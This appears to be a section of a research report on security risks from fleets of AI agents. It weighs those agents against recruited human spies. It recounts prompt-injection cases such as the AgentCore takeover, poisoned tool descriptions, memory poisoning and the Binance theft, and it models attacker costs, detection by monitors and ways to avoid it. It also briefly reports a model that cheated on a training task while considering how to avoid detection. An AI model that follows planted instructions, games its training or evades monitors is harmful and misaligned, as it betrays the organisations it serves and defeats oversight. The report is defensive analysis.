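Both scans looked for familiar phrases on public pages. An intelligence service would try to avoid any phrase that a filter is likely to recognise. It could also set up a page that shows hidden instructions only to the AI agents it wants to attack, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss this. The scans are good evidence that amateur injections are common and mostly harmless, but they provide little evidence about what a capable service might have planted.

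### From one AI agent to the others

An attacker who has subverted one AI agent may be able to use it to compromise others. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated this on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for companies that run their own AI agents. One injection into a publicly accessible agent was enough to compromise all the others in the same customer account and region, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026).

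Zenity's injection made the first agent reveal its own temporary login. The platform's default permissions let anyone with that login read, change or delete the other agents, so Zenity didn't have to trick each one in turn. Shared permissions can cause this kind of common-mode failure even in a fleet with no shared weights. Using several different models would not have stopped the second stage of this attack, because it did not depend on how any model responded to a text.

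Researchers had already warned about this kind of weakness in April 2026, when Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a setup tool for AgentCore gave agents permissions across a whole account, so any agent could read and alter every other agent's memory. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, AWS replied that nobody should use those default permissions in a live system. The advice is sensible, but busy customers may well keep the defaults.

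Agents can also pick up instructions from a tool they share. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes a test in which the attacker controlled a tool that a company's agents could use. The tool's description contained an instruction to call it at the end of every conversation and give it the user's request and the agent's answer. The attack worked without the company reinstalling any agent, and one of the affected agents in the example was the chief financial officer's personal assistant. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* warns that messages between agents are another route, because one agent's output becomes another's input.

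Poisoning a shared source takes less work than sending a separate message to every copy, but it doesn't always reach more copies. Suppose a ministry runs 1,000 copies of a model, and a copy that reads planted instructions follows them one time in five. If the attacker emails every copy and they all read the message, about 200 will follow it. If the attacker instead changes one page in a shared library and 50 copies read it before somebody corrects it, about ten will.

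The attacker can also adapt an email to each copy's job, whereas everyone who opens the library page sees the same text. But one altered page may attract less attention than 1,000 emails from a stranger. A software update reaches every copy that installs it, whatever its job, but the attacker first has to break into the supplier.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of Binance's AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) uses Binance's incident report to describe how the theft began with attacks on individual employees.

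In June, a Binance engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer through a genuine job site, posing as a project director. He went through two rounds of interviews, the second with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. He then downloaded a test assignment onto his work computer, and the malware in it got past Binance's security software.

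On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. Nine days later they started the theft on one of these computers, using credentials stolen from the other. Binance detected it that day, but the thieves were still taking money nearly four hours after the first withdrawal, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

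Binance has not said what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions a flaw in the tool, but the Binance statement it quotes refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling". The attackers may have used a prompt injection, or they may simply have given the tool orders from the engineer's computer, in which case it was obeying what looked like an authorised user. It is also unclear whether they subverted one copy or several.

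Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the new element in the attack. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, he told The Jerusalem Post that security experts discuss what hackers might do with AI more often than the risk from AI tools a company already has. By his account, the rest of the attack, including the fake recruiter, infected software and reused passwords, did not require a language model.

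Segal's reading is consistent with what Binance has disclosed. The day after the theft, one security expert said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that there was no sign of AI, perhaps partly because investigators looking for an attacker's AI could easily overlook the victim's. But Segal was interpreting Binance's report, and his comments don't establish how important the tool was. The attackers might have reached the other two computers without it.

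The theft shows that an intelligence service can combine deceiving people with subverting software. The attackers spent months pursuing individual engineers, much as the sham consulting firms pursued American officials, and then used the AI tool to get from one computer to three. A ministry faces the same risk, because an official who opens a malicious file can give an attacker access to copies of an AI model that outsiders can't email.

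### How long a subverted copy can last

None of the cases here shows a subverted AI agent lasting for years, as spies such as Ana Montes did, though AI agents haven't been doing office work long enough for a fair comparison.

The text used to inject a copy may remain after that copy's session ends. An EchoLeak email would have stayed in the employee's mailbox, and Copilot could have retrieved it again for a later question. The attacker only has to leave the text in place to keep such an attack going, whereas a case officer has to keep meeting and reassuring a spy.

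Injections on web pages can survive for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older versions of the pages where they had found injections, and 66% of those with a version from a year earlier already contained one then. This figure overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because a search on any one date is more likely to find an injection that stays up for years than one that lasts a week. In January 2026 the researchers rechecked injections written into the body of a page, and about a third were gone, some because a job advert or other listing had closed.

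Memory poisoning makes an attack's effects last. In a demonstration by Zenity, a poisoned memory contained an instruction to encrypt the data an agent wrote to a company's customer records, and the agent followed it in every later conversation. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI agent security*, that separate research teams had demonstrated four attacks on AI agents within ten days, including memory poisoning. Replacing the model might not fix the problem, because the new model would read the same memory and might obey it. A ministry would be wiser to delete the poisoned entry.

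The damage can also continue after a company removes the agent, just as a dismissed spy can still get in with copied keys. Cline removed its bug-sorting agent on 9 February, but the stolen token still worked eight days later.

### How quickly developers fix the flaws

The time from report to repair has ranged from about a day to about five months.

| Flaw | Reported or noticed | Fixed | Time taken |
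|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier email flaw in Copilot | February 2024 | July 2024 | About 5 months |
| EchoLeak in Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| Tampered release of Amazon Q | 23 July 2025 | By 24 July 2025 | About 1 day |
| Cline's bug-sorting agent | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | 39 days |
| Project files that run commands in Amazon Q | 20 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 22 days |

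*Trust No AI* (2024) gives the dates for the first flaw, and SC Media gives those for the last, which is an ordinary software flaw in an AI tool rather than a prompt injection. Amazon could deal with the tampered release quickly because it only had to remove some code. Cline took 39 days, mostly because it failed to read its messages, and needed only a day once it acted. To fix EchoLeak, Microsoft had to change how Copilot handled outside content without breaking a product that many businesses relied on.

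These times start when somebody reported or noticed the problem, so they leave out any earlier period when an attacker could have used the flaw unnoticed. Cline's agent, for example, had been vulnerable for 11 days before the report.

A single repair can protect every copy of an AI system. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. A ministry with 50 recruited officials has no single fix that would deal with all of them. But the repair is only this easy if the supplier runs the software. The harmful code in the Amazon Q extension remained on the computers of everyone who had installed it, so AWS had to tell them, and anyone who had made their own version of the extension, to update.

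Fixes also tend to close one route and leave the underlying weakness in place. The Copilot attack of 2024 began with an email and sent stolen information out in a link that the user had to click. About six months after Microsoft fixed that flaw, Aim found EchoLeak, which also began with an email and hid information in a web address, but needed no click. Microsoft then began to strip some links and images from outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral. This makes it harder to get information out, but a model may still follow a stranger's instructions and do harm in another way.

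Other developers have had the same experience. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (AWS, 2025) describes further prompt injection flaws that AWS had to address three months after the tampered release. The AI agent Manus could already recognise many malicious instructions in emails, but in 2026 researchers at Salt Labs got past this protection by disguising theirs. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus warned its owner only after running the hidden code. Manus's developers have since fixed the flaw.

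A fix may take longer to reach copies on a closed network, because the supplier can't update them from its own servers. The ministry's staff have to bring in the new version and will probably want to test it first. Meanwhile, a foreign service could read about the flaw in a public bulletin and use it against the ministry, if it could get a text onto the network. None of the repairs in the table involved a closed network, so they don't indicate how long this delay would be.

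### Gaps in the public record

The companies have published little about how many copies attackers tried to subvert. Microsoft's statement that it knew of no attacks on its customers is reassuring, but Microsoft could only know of attacks it was able to detect. None of the companies has said how many copies read a planted text and ignored it, so there is no success rate from these incidents to compare with the laboratory results.

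Some reports of hijacked AI describe attackers misusing copies of a model that they run themselves. In October 2026 the security company Straiker said that criminals had used Claude, Grok and Kimi against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America, according to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*. The criminals had reportedly got past the models' safeguards by posing as authorised security testers. They had not subverted AI agents that worked for the banks, and Anthropic could cut off their access to Claude by revoking a credential.

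None of the cases involves an outsider subverting a fleet of military or intelligence AI agents. The Binance theft comes closest, because the FBI attributes it to North Korea, but the target was a company and the attackers wanted money. The absence of a military case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an intelligence service that had subverted a ministry's AI agents would keep it secret, and the ministry, if it found out, would probably classify the details.

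## Models of attacker cost, yield and exposure

No public record shows how much a foreign intelligence service has spent on subverting copies of an AI agent, or how many it subverted. Simple arithmetic can still show when attacking copies would cost less than recruiting officials, and which unknown numbers matter most.

### Attacks that scale

Computer criminals have faced a similar choice for decades. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, distinguished targeted attacks, whose cost doubles when the number of victims doubles, from scalable attacks, whose cost rises more slowly. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explained at the time that someone equipped to send five million phishing emails can send ten million for hardly any more.

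One of Herley's examples is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the spammers only broke even, the same money would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for one tailored to them. That success rate is 4.5 times as high, which isn't enough to make up for reaching 900,000 times fewer people.

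A targeted attacker has to pick victims who are worth far more than average. This works only if a few victims hold most of the value and the attacker can tell from outside who they are. A ministry suits a case officer well because a few officials see the most important secrets, and job titles often reveal who these officials are.

Some schemes scale only at the start. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the example of a scam in which a supposed Nigerian prince offers millions of people easy money. The same email goes to everybody, but a person then has to work on each victim who replies. The sham consulting firms that advertised to American officials had the same problem.

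One attack can work on many computers because so many of them are alike. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, even if the lock has the same design, but someone who finds a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make one card that opens every room. In *Class Breaks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) uses the title phrase for a flaw that defeats a whole class of systems at once. He compares it to a flood, which hits every house in a neighbourhood or none, whereas burglars hit a few houses each year. An attacker, unlike a flood, searches for such a flaw and keeps using it until somebody fixes it.

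A text that worked on every copy of an AI model would be a class break. Most texts researchers have tested work on only some copies or in some settings, so a realistic calculation should include a success rate.

### The cost of each insider

Suppose an intelligence service spends c on each attempt to recruit an official, and a share s of attempts succeed. The service makes 1/s attempts on average for each success, so a recruited spy costs c/s.

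To attack a fleet, the service pays a one-off cost F to find a text that works and a further cost d to deliver it to each copy. If it reaches m copies and turns a share q of them, it spends F + dm and gets qm insiders. The cost of each turned copy is:

F/(qm) + d/q

A larger fleet spreads the search cost F over more copies, but no fleet is large enough to bring the cost of a turned copy below d/q. Setting the whole expression equal to c/s and solving for m gives the break-even number of copies, above which the attack costs less per insider than recruitment:

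m = F / (qc/s − d)

In this illustrative example, an attempted recruitment costs $50,000 and one in ten succeeds, so each spy costs an average of $500,000. Finding an attack on the AI model costs $2 million, delivering it costs $1,000 a copy, and it works on 20% of the copies it reaches. The attack breaks even with recruitment at 2,000,000 / (0.2 × 500,000 − 1,000), or just over 20 copies, so the service must reach at least 21 copies for each subverted copy to cost less than a spy.

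| Copies reached | Copies turned | Total cost | Cost per turned copy | Spies for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | $2.01 million | $1,005,000 | 4 |
| 50 | 10 | $2.05 million | $205,000 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 200 | $3 million | $15,000 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | $7 million | $7,000 | 14 |

At 50 copies, the service spends nearly all its money on the search, so doubling the number of copies would raise the total cost by only about 2%. At 5,000 copies, it spends more on delivery than on the search, and doubling the number would raise the total by 71%. The attack is therefore highly scalable within one ministry but less so across a whole government.

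The search cost is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Timm and colleagues estimated jailbreak prices far below $2 million, but their estimates leave out wages and don't cover prompt injection. The cost of a spy also varies, and volunteers are much cheaper.

The break-even number is proportional to F, so if the search cost $200,000, three copies would be enough, and even a small office would be worth attacking. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that makes the same argument about ordinary software. If AI makes it much cheaper to find flaws, criminals can profit from attacking thousands of niche programs that weren't worth the effort before.

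*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers, also finds a threshold. Its attacker chooses between an AI model that many financial firms share and softer targets at individual firms. The shared model is better defended, and attacking it is more likely to bring retaliation, so the attacker prefers it only once enough AI agents depend on it. Better defences and a greater risk that the victims will identify the attacker both raise this threshold.

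Nagaraj and Lee expect profit-seeking criminals to stick mostly to easier targets, and some states to care very little about cost. They conclude that a history of small criminal attacks is little help in estimating the risk of a large attack by a state. The incentives do differ in this way, but their theory is hard to test because it sets aside most of the historical record.

### What removes the cost advantage

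Attacking the fleet is never cheaper than recruiting spies if d/q is at least c/s. With the example's values, that happens once delivery costs $100,000 a copy. Delivery might cost that much on a closed network, if the service had to recruit a separate accomplice to bring the text to each copy. Reaching one copy would then cost as much as recruiting a spy, and the service would do better to have the accomplices steal the files themselves.

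If one accomplice could alter a page that 50 copies read, delivery would cost $10,000 a copy and each turned copy would cost $250,000, half the price of a spy. Recruiting spies would be cheaper, whatever the size of the fleet, if each accomplice could reach only five copies.

Delivery also gets cheaper if the copies pass the text on to each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections sent from one AI agent to another succeeded 31% of the time. At that rate, if every turned copy wrote to two new ones, each would turn 0.62 of a copy on average, and the service would end up with about 2.6 turned copies, including the original, for each one it turned itself. If every turned copy wrote to four new ones, each would turn more than one on average, and the text could spread through much of the fleet at no extra cost. Nagaraj and Lee analyse the same tipping point and suggest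 dividing a fleet into segments that can't freely contact each other.

A low success rate raises the attacker's cost per subverted copy because the service also pays to reach the copies that ignore the text. In a ministry with 50 copies, the example attack is cheaper than recruitment only if it works on more than 8.2% of them. If it worked on 1%, it would be cheaper only with more than 500 copies, and at 0.2% it would not be cheaper with any number of copies. These rates apply to the finished text, after the service has discarded its failures, so they aren't comparable to average success rates in hacking competitions, which include weak attempts.

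An organisation that uses several AI models can force an intelligence service to run several searches for jailbreaks. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many different jailbreak texts it takes to beat every model in a group. They searched for a text that beat as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. A model that several texts could beat therefore counted only once.

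A group of eight models from five developers took 5.4 texts on average. After the researchers trained all eight on answers from DeepSeek-R1, the average fell to 4.1. For a group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 after the same training, and to 1.7 after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. Models with different names can therefore come to share weaknesses if their developers train them on the same source.

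If each text cost $2 million to find, a service that needed 5.4 of them would pay $10.8 million, and the break-even number would rise from 21 copies to 110. This estimate is rough because the researchers had full access to the models and tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. The service would also have to know which model each copy ran, or send several texts to every copy, but it could skip the models that were hardest to subvert.

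The calculation so far treats an insider as a one-time purchase, but a service may want sources for years. Suppose it wants them for five years and handling a spy costs $100,000 a year, which raises the cost of each spy to $1 million. If the ministry changes its AI model twice a year and no attack works on the next model, the service has to find and deliver ten attacks. Keeping ten of the 50 copies turned would then cost $20.5 million, or about $2 million per turned copy, and the break-even number would be 106 copies.

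However, few spies in recent known cases lasted five years, and attacks often carry over to a newer model from the same developer. Both facts make the fleet attack compare better with recruiting spies than it does in this example.

### The chance of staying unreported

Every delivery gives somebody a chance to notice the attack. If each one has the same independent probability δ of leading to a report, the chance that nobody reports any of m deliveries is:

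(1 − δ)ᵐ

If δ is one in a thousand, the attack has a 95% chance of staying unreported after 50 copies, 37% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 5,000.

A single report may lead security staff to every copy that received the text. If so, reaching more copies can leave the service with fewer insiders. The expected number that remain turned and unexposed is qm(1 − δ)ᵐ, which is highest when m is about 1/δ. In the example, this maximum comes at 1,000 copies reached, of which the service can expect to keep 74. If it reached 5,000, it would turn 1,000 at first but could expect to keep only about seven.

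If officials reported one approach in 20, an intelligence service that made 50 approaches would have only an 8% chance of avoiding a report. Officials probably report approaches more often than that. But a report might expose only one case officer and one cover story, and not the spies whom other officers had recruited in other ways.

A single monitoring program may check every copy of a model, so it is a poor assumption that detection is independent across copies. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, deal with a similar problem when they calculate how likely a model is to give only safe answers over many attempts, and their method also works for detection. Let u be the chance that one delivery of a given text goes unreported. If u varies from text to text, the chance that k deliveries all go unreported is the average of uᵏ, which is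 higher than the average u raised to the power k.

Suppose a shared monitor recognises one text in a thousand and reports it every time. The average risk that a single delivery is reported is still one in a thousand. But a text that gets past this monitor once will always get past it, so the attack has a 99.9% chance of staying unreported whether the text goes to one copy or to 5,000.

Real monitors probably fall between these extremes. If a monitor could not detect half of all texts and caught the other half with probability 0.002 per delivery, the average risk of detection per delivery would again be one in a thousand. The attack would have a 57% chance of staying unreported after 1,000 copies and 50% after 5,000, compared with 37% and 0.7% under independence.

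A ministry is more likely to catch an attack if its monitor compares what different copies receive. If the monitor flagged any unfamiliar text that appeared in 20 mailboxes, the service could safely send the same text to up to 19, but the attack would be certain to fail at 20. Herley (2016) points out that scalable attacks in general are very visible. The service could reword the text for each copy, but checking that every version still worked would raise the cost of delivery.

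### Sabotage, spying and the timing of an attack

A service that has a working attack must also decide when to use it. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) study this decision for any secret way into a rival's computers, and compare it with choosing when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. A service that waits for an important occasion risks the enemy discovering the double agent first.

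Their theory depends mostly on two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that the method will still work next year if the state uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state holds it back. The state knows what is at stake today but can only guess about later years, so it sets a threshold and uses the method whenever the stakes are at least that high. The value of the method is then:

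V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is what a dollar next year is worth today.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set each year by the roll of a die. With w at 0.9 and persistence at 80%, a state whose method has only 10% stealth should wait until the stakes are three or higher. If stealth is 70%, it should use the method every year, whatever the stakes. The state should also be more patient if a few occasions matter far more than the rest. It should be less patient if persistence is low, because the method will soon stop working even if it isn't used.

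Axelrod and Iliev treat stealth as a property of the method and its target. An intelligence service attacking a fleet of AI copies can partly control how stealthy its attack is by choosing how many copies to reach.

A service planning a single act of sabotage, such as deleting a ministry's files on the day a war begins, loses little if everyone knows about the attack the next morning, so it should reach as many copies as it can. It should also deliver the text as late as possible, because one that sits in 5,000 mailboxes for a month may attract attention before it has done anything. Iran's similarly wide and obvious attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, and the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days.

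Slow sabotage is more like spying. The Stuxnet computer worm made some centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant speed up in short bursts instead of destroying them outright. It avoided detection for 17 months and disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges.

Monitoring is a weak defence against damage that is instant and permanent. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of monitoring can lower the probability of an act that causes such damage. The proof is short because they assume that monitoring doesn't affect how often AI agents attempt one. The practical lesson is still sound, and a ministry can apply it by removing the permission to delete files, or by requiring a delay or a human confirmation so that a monitor has time to intervene.

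A spying service wants much the same thing every year, so it can use its attack continually. The formula then reduces to V = G/(1 − wS). If each copy has a one in a thousand chance each year of leading someone to report the attack, and nothing else can end it, S is 95% for an attack on 50 copies. With w at 0.9, that attack is worth 6.9 times its yearly gain. An attack on 5,000 copies is worth only 1.0 times its yearly gain, because somebody will almost certainly report it in the first year.

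Narrow use is therefore better if the 5,000 copies together bring in less than about seven times as much a year as the best 50. If every copy were equally valuable, all 5,000 would bring in 100 times as much, and the service would do better to take everything in one year and lose the attack. So stealth justifies narrow spying only if the extra copies add much less per copy than the best 50.

Frequent model changes reduce the benefit of caution too. Suppose there is also a 50% chance each year that the ministry installs a new model on which the attack fails. Using just the best 50 copies is then better only if all 5,000 bring in less than 1.7 times as much. Frequent updates limit how long a spy can use the models, but they also encourage the spy to take as much as possible while the attack still works.

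### How much each extra insider adds

The value of extra copies depends on how much their access overlaps. The table shows the share of its target files that an intelligence service could get from different numbers of subverted copies.

| What each copy can read | 1 copy | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the files | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A random 20% of the files | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
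| A different 2% of the files | 2% | 20% | 100% |

If all the copies search the same library, a second one gives the service only a spare, and the spare isn't worth much because one report may expose both. If each copy can instead read a random fifth of the files, the eleventh adds only about two percentage points to the share the service can read. Fifty copies are worth 50 times as much as one only if they work in different offices with separate files, which also makes them harder to reach with a single altered page.

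Stolen files are also useless until someone reads and acts on them. Herley (2016) notes that stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, because thieves can't find enough people to move the money. An intelligence service could use its own AI models to read what the copies send, but it would still need people to judge what mattered. A government that acts on a secret may also reveal that it has a source.

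The number of subverted copies matters much more when they act together. If only one copy leaves a warning out of a minister's briefing, the minister may still read it in a summary that another copy wrote for a different department, but may never see it if every copy leaves it out. Likewise, a ministry can recover from one copy's deletions more easily than from losing its files and backups at the same moment. An intelligence service could try to coordinate 50 officials this way, but it would have to give them all the same orders in secret and trust that nobody lost their nerve, whereas it can coordinate copies by putting the date in the attack text.

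For ordinary spying, one well-placed human source may be worth more than many copies. In the cost example, one spy costs the service as much as 2.4 subverted copies if the attack reaches 50 copies, 33 if it reaches 1,000 and 71 if it reaches 5,000. Aldrich Ames's list of CIA sources would have been worth more than even 71 copies that mostly booked travel and tidied up minutes. A human source can also report what people said in an unrecorded meeting, explain which of two rival officials is likely to win an argument, and answer questions that the service thinks of later.

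But a copy can be well placed too. One that handles the minister's mail might have access to more than any single official. A service that wants only that copy is a targeted attacker in Herley's sense and can't spread the search cost over others. By the formula, turning one chosen copy costs about $10 million, 20 times as much as recruiting a spy. The cost falls to about $2 million if the service can keep sending the same text until it works, though each attempt might be reported. Recruiting one particular official could be just as expensive, because the $500,000 average is for a service that can move on to someone else when an official refuses.

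## Counterintelligence assumptions and how they hold for copied insiders

A ministry that tries to catch spies among its officials usually relies on seven assumptions. Traitors are few and turn independently of one another. Their motives and lifestyles leave signs. A second person is a check on the first, and compartments limit what any one spy can give away. Separate sources corroborate each other, and fear of punishment deters most people. Several of these fail when the insiders are copies of one AI model, but some have also failed badly with people.

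### Few traitors, turning one at a time

Herbig found only 209 American spies in almost seven decades, so security officers expect most of their suspicions to be wrong. Suppose a ministry has 5,000 officials, five of whom are spies, and its monitoring flags 80% of spies and 1% of everyone else. The monitoring will flag about 54 people, only four of them spies, and investigators will have to look into each one separately.

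Now suppose the ministry monitors 5,000 copies of a model equally well. On most days nobody has turned any of them, and there are about 50 alarms, all false. If an attack turns 1,000 copies, there are about 840 alarms, of which 800 are true. Security staff could tell from the increase alone that something had happened, and they should then look for a text that all the flagged copies had read.

This helps only against a large attack that the monitor can recognise. If a foreign intelligence service turned five copies, they would be as hard to spot among the false alarms as five human spies.

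People do sometimes turn together, as in John Walker's spy ring, but each member of a ring still has to agree to join.

### Motives and lifestyles

Security officers look for debts, sudden wealth, grievances and odd travel, but these signs are unreliable even for people. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) notes that Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Robert Hanssen, who worked in FBI counterintelligence, spied for Moscow for more than two decades, and the FBI identified him only with evidence from a Russian source.

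A copy of a model has no bank account or marriage to investigate. Martin and Mercer suggest rough equivalents for vetting an AI system. The developer's documentation could serve as a CV, the country where the system was built as a nationality, and a public record of past misbehaviour as a criminal record. These might help a ministry choose a supplier, but they are the same for every copy of the model, so they can't show which copies an attacker has subverted.

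The planted text is the closest thing an injected copy has to a motive. If the ministry records everything its copies read, an investigator can find the exact paragraph that subverted the copy, whereas there is no comparable record of why an official became a spy. The investigator still has to recognise the paragraph, which may look like part of an ordinary business email.

In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones because they can absorb more information and are better at spotting patterns in it. Their prediction is more plausible for a model that schemes for its own ends than for one that follows instructions in a stranger's email, since the latter has no plan of its own to hide.

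Investigators may also be able to look inside the model. Anthropic has developed a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, though Graves calls the translation partial. According to Graves, the tool suggested that two Claude models believed they were being tested more often than they said so in their written answers. In another case, a model cheated on a training task while its internal activity showed it considering how to avoid detection. These examples concern a model's own misbehaviour, so they don't show how well the tool would reveal an injection.

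### The two-person rule

Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action, so that one traitor can't carry it out alone. How much this helps depends on how closely the two people's failures are linked. If each betrays the organisation with probability p, and the correlation between them is ρ, the chance that both do so is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

At a correlation of 0, one person's betrayal makes the other's no more likely, and at a correlation of 1, either both betray the organisation or neither does. The table shows the results when p is one in a thousand.

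| Correlation | Chance that both betray |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

If two insiders' betrayals are fully correlated, the second person adds no protection. When each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying, even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in practice, makes a joint betrayal 11 times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. When each insider's chance of betraying is small, the correlation is roughly the chance that the second betrays given that the first has.

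In the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, few attacks on Claude models succeeded, but at least half of those that did worked again. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two copies of one model that read the same text in the same situation. A copy that approves another's work is in a different situation, however. If it sees only the finished draft and not the email that contained the attack, the attacker has to get a second attack text into the draft.

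A model from another supplier may not be much more independent than a second copy. In tests by Korgul and colleagues, the overlap between the attacks that beat GPT-5 and those that beat Claude Sonnet 3.7 implies a correlation of about 0.66. A ministry therefore shouldn't rely on a combined failure rate calculated by multiplying the two models' rates. The correlation comes from a different test with much higher success rates, so it doesn't show that another supplier's model is a worse check than a second copy.

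Ghanem (2026) applies similar mathematics to AI models that write software and other models that check it in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The criteria in security standards often include whether the checker has its own managers, budget and technical staff. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all these criteria and still license the same model, and so share its blind spots. Using another supplier removes only some of the overlap, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public text.

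Evidence for this comes from honest mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment on independently written programs, using 48 programs written by AI. Ghanem says that two such repetitions in 2026 found substantial common-mode failure.

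Ghanem also proposes a way to measure the problem. A ministry could compare how often the checking model misses errors made by the model it checks with how often it misses independently planted errors. The same test would work for injections. If the checker missed 30% of the texts that had fooled the first model but only 3% of other attack texts, the two models' failures would be closely linked.

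A simple rule can be more independent than a second model. A program that blocks all email to addresses outside the ministry doesn't interpret the attacker's text, so no wording can change what it blocks. It stops only one kind of theft, though. A human approver can also be independent, but Ghanem warns that the approver loses this independence by reading the model's verdict before forming a view.

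Checks can also fail because nobody takes responsibility for them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager gave separate parts of a job to eight programmers. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal and a cost goal that no program could meet together. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's.

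The agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap across the models tested. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from combining a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

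Nobody was attacking these teams, and all of them used Anthropic's models, but the experiment suggests that a ministry should assign checking to a particular copy rather than assume that 50 copies will watch one another. That copy then becomes an obvious target, and because it has the same weights as the others, a text that subverts them may subvert it too.

### Compartments and the CIA's losses in China and Iran

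An intelligence service divides its secrets into compartments so that each person knows only what the job requires. Despite such precautions, the CIA lost most of its network of spies in China between late 2010 and 2012. The case shows that spies recruited separately over many years can be lost at about the same time.

Reports differ on the number of deaths. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) puts the number of people executed at around 30, including some who were merely close to the CIA's sources. Dorfman and McLaughlin (2018), in *The CIA's communications suffered a catastrophic compromise. It started in Iran*, say more than two dozen sources died. The 2025 Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes says China executed or imprisoned as many as two dozen. All these accounts depend heavily on unnamed former officials,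 so the exact number is uncertain.

Investigators suspected Jerry Lee, a former CIA officer whom, according to court documents, China had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. But former officials told Foreign Policy that Lee alone couldn't explain the losses, because he didn't know the sources' identities, which were compartmented. The CIA's communications system seemed to explain how quickly and accurately the Chinese acted against the sources.

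The CIA gave new sources a temporary system for exchanging messages over the internet, in case one of them turned out to be a double agent. This system was supposed to be separate from the main one, which was for vetted sources. But a technical error connected the two, and when the FBI and the National Security Agency tested the temporary system, they found that an expert could get from it into the main one. The investigators concluded that this flaw, careless spycraft and a probable informer had together destroyed the network.

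Iran had found a weakness in a similar system. It used Google to identify the websites that hid the CIA's messages, according to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018). Axios adds that it is unclear whether Iran and China worked together. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that a CIA contractor, John Reidy, had recognised the vulnerability years earlier. It also quotes an estimate that the vulnerability potentially compromised close to 70% of the agency's operations worldwide.

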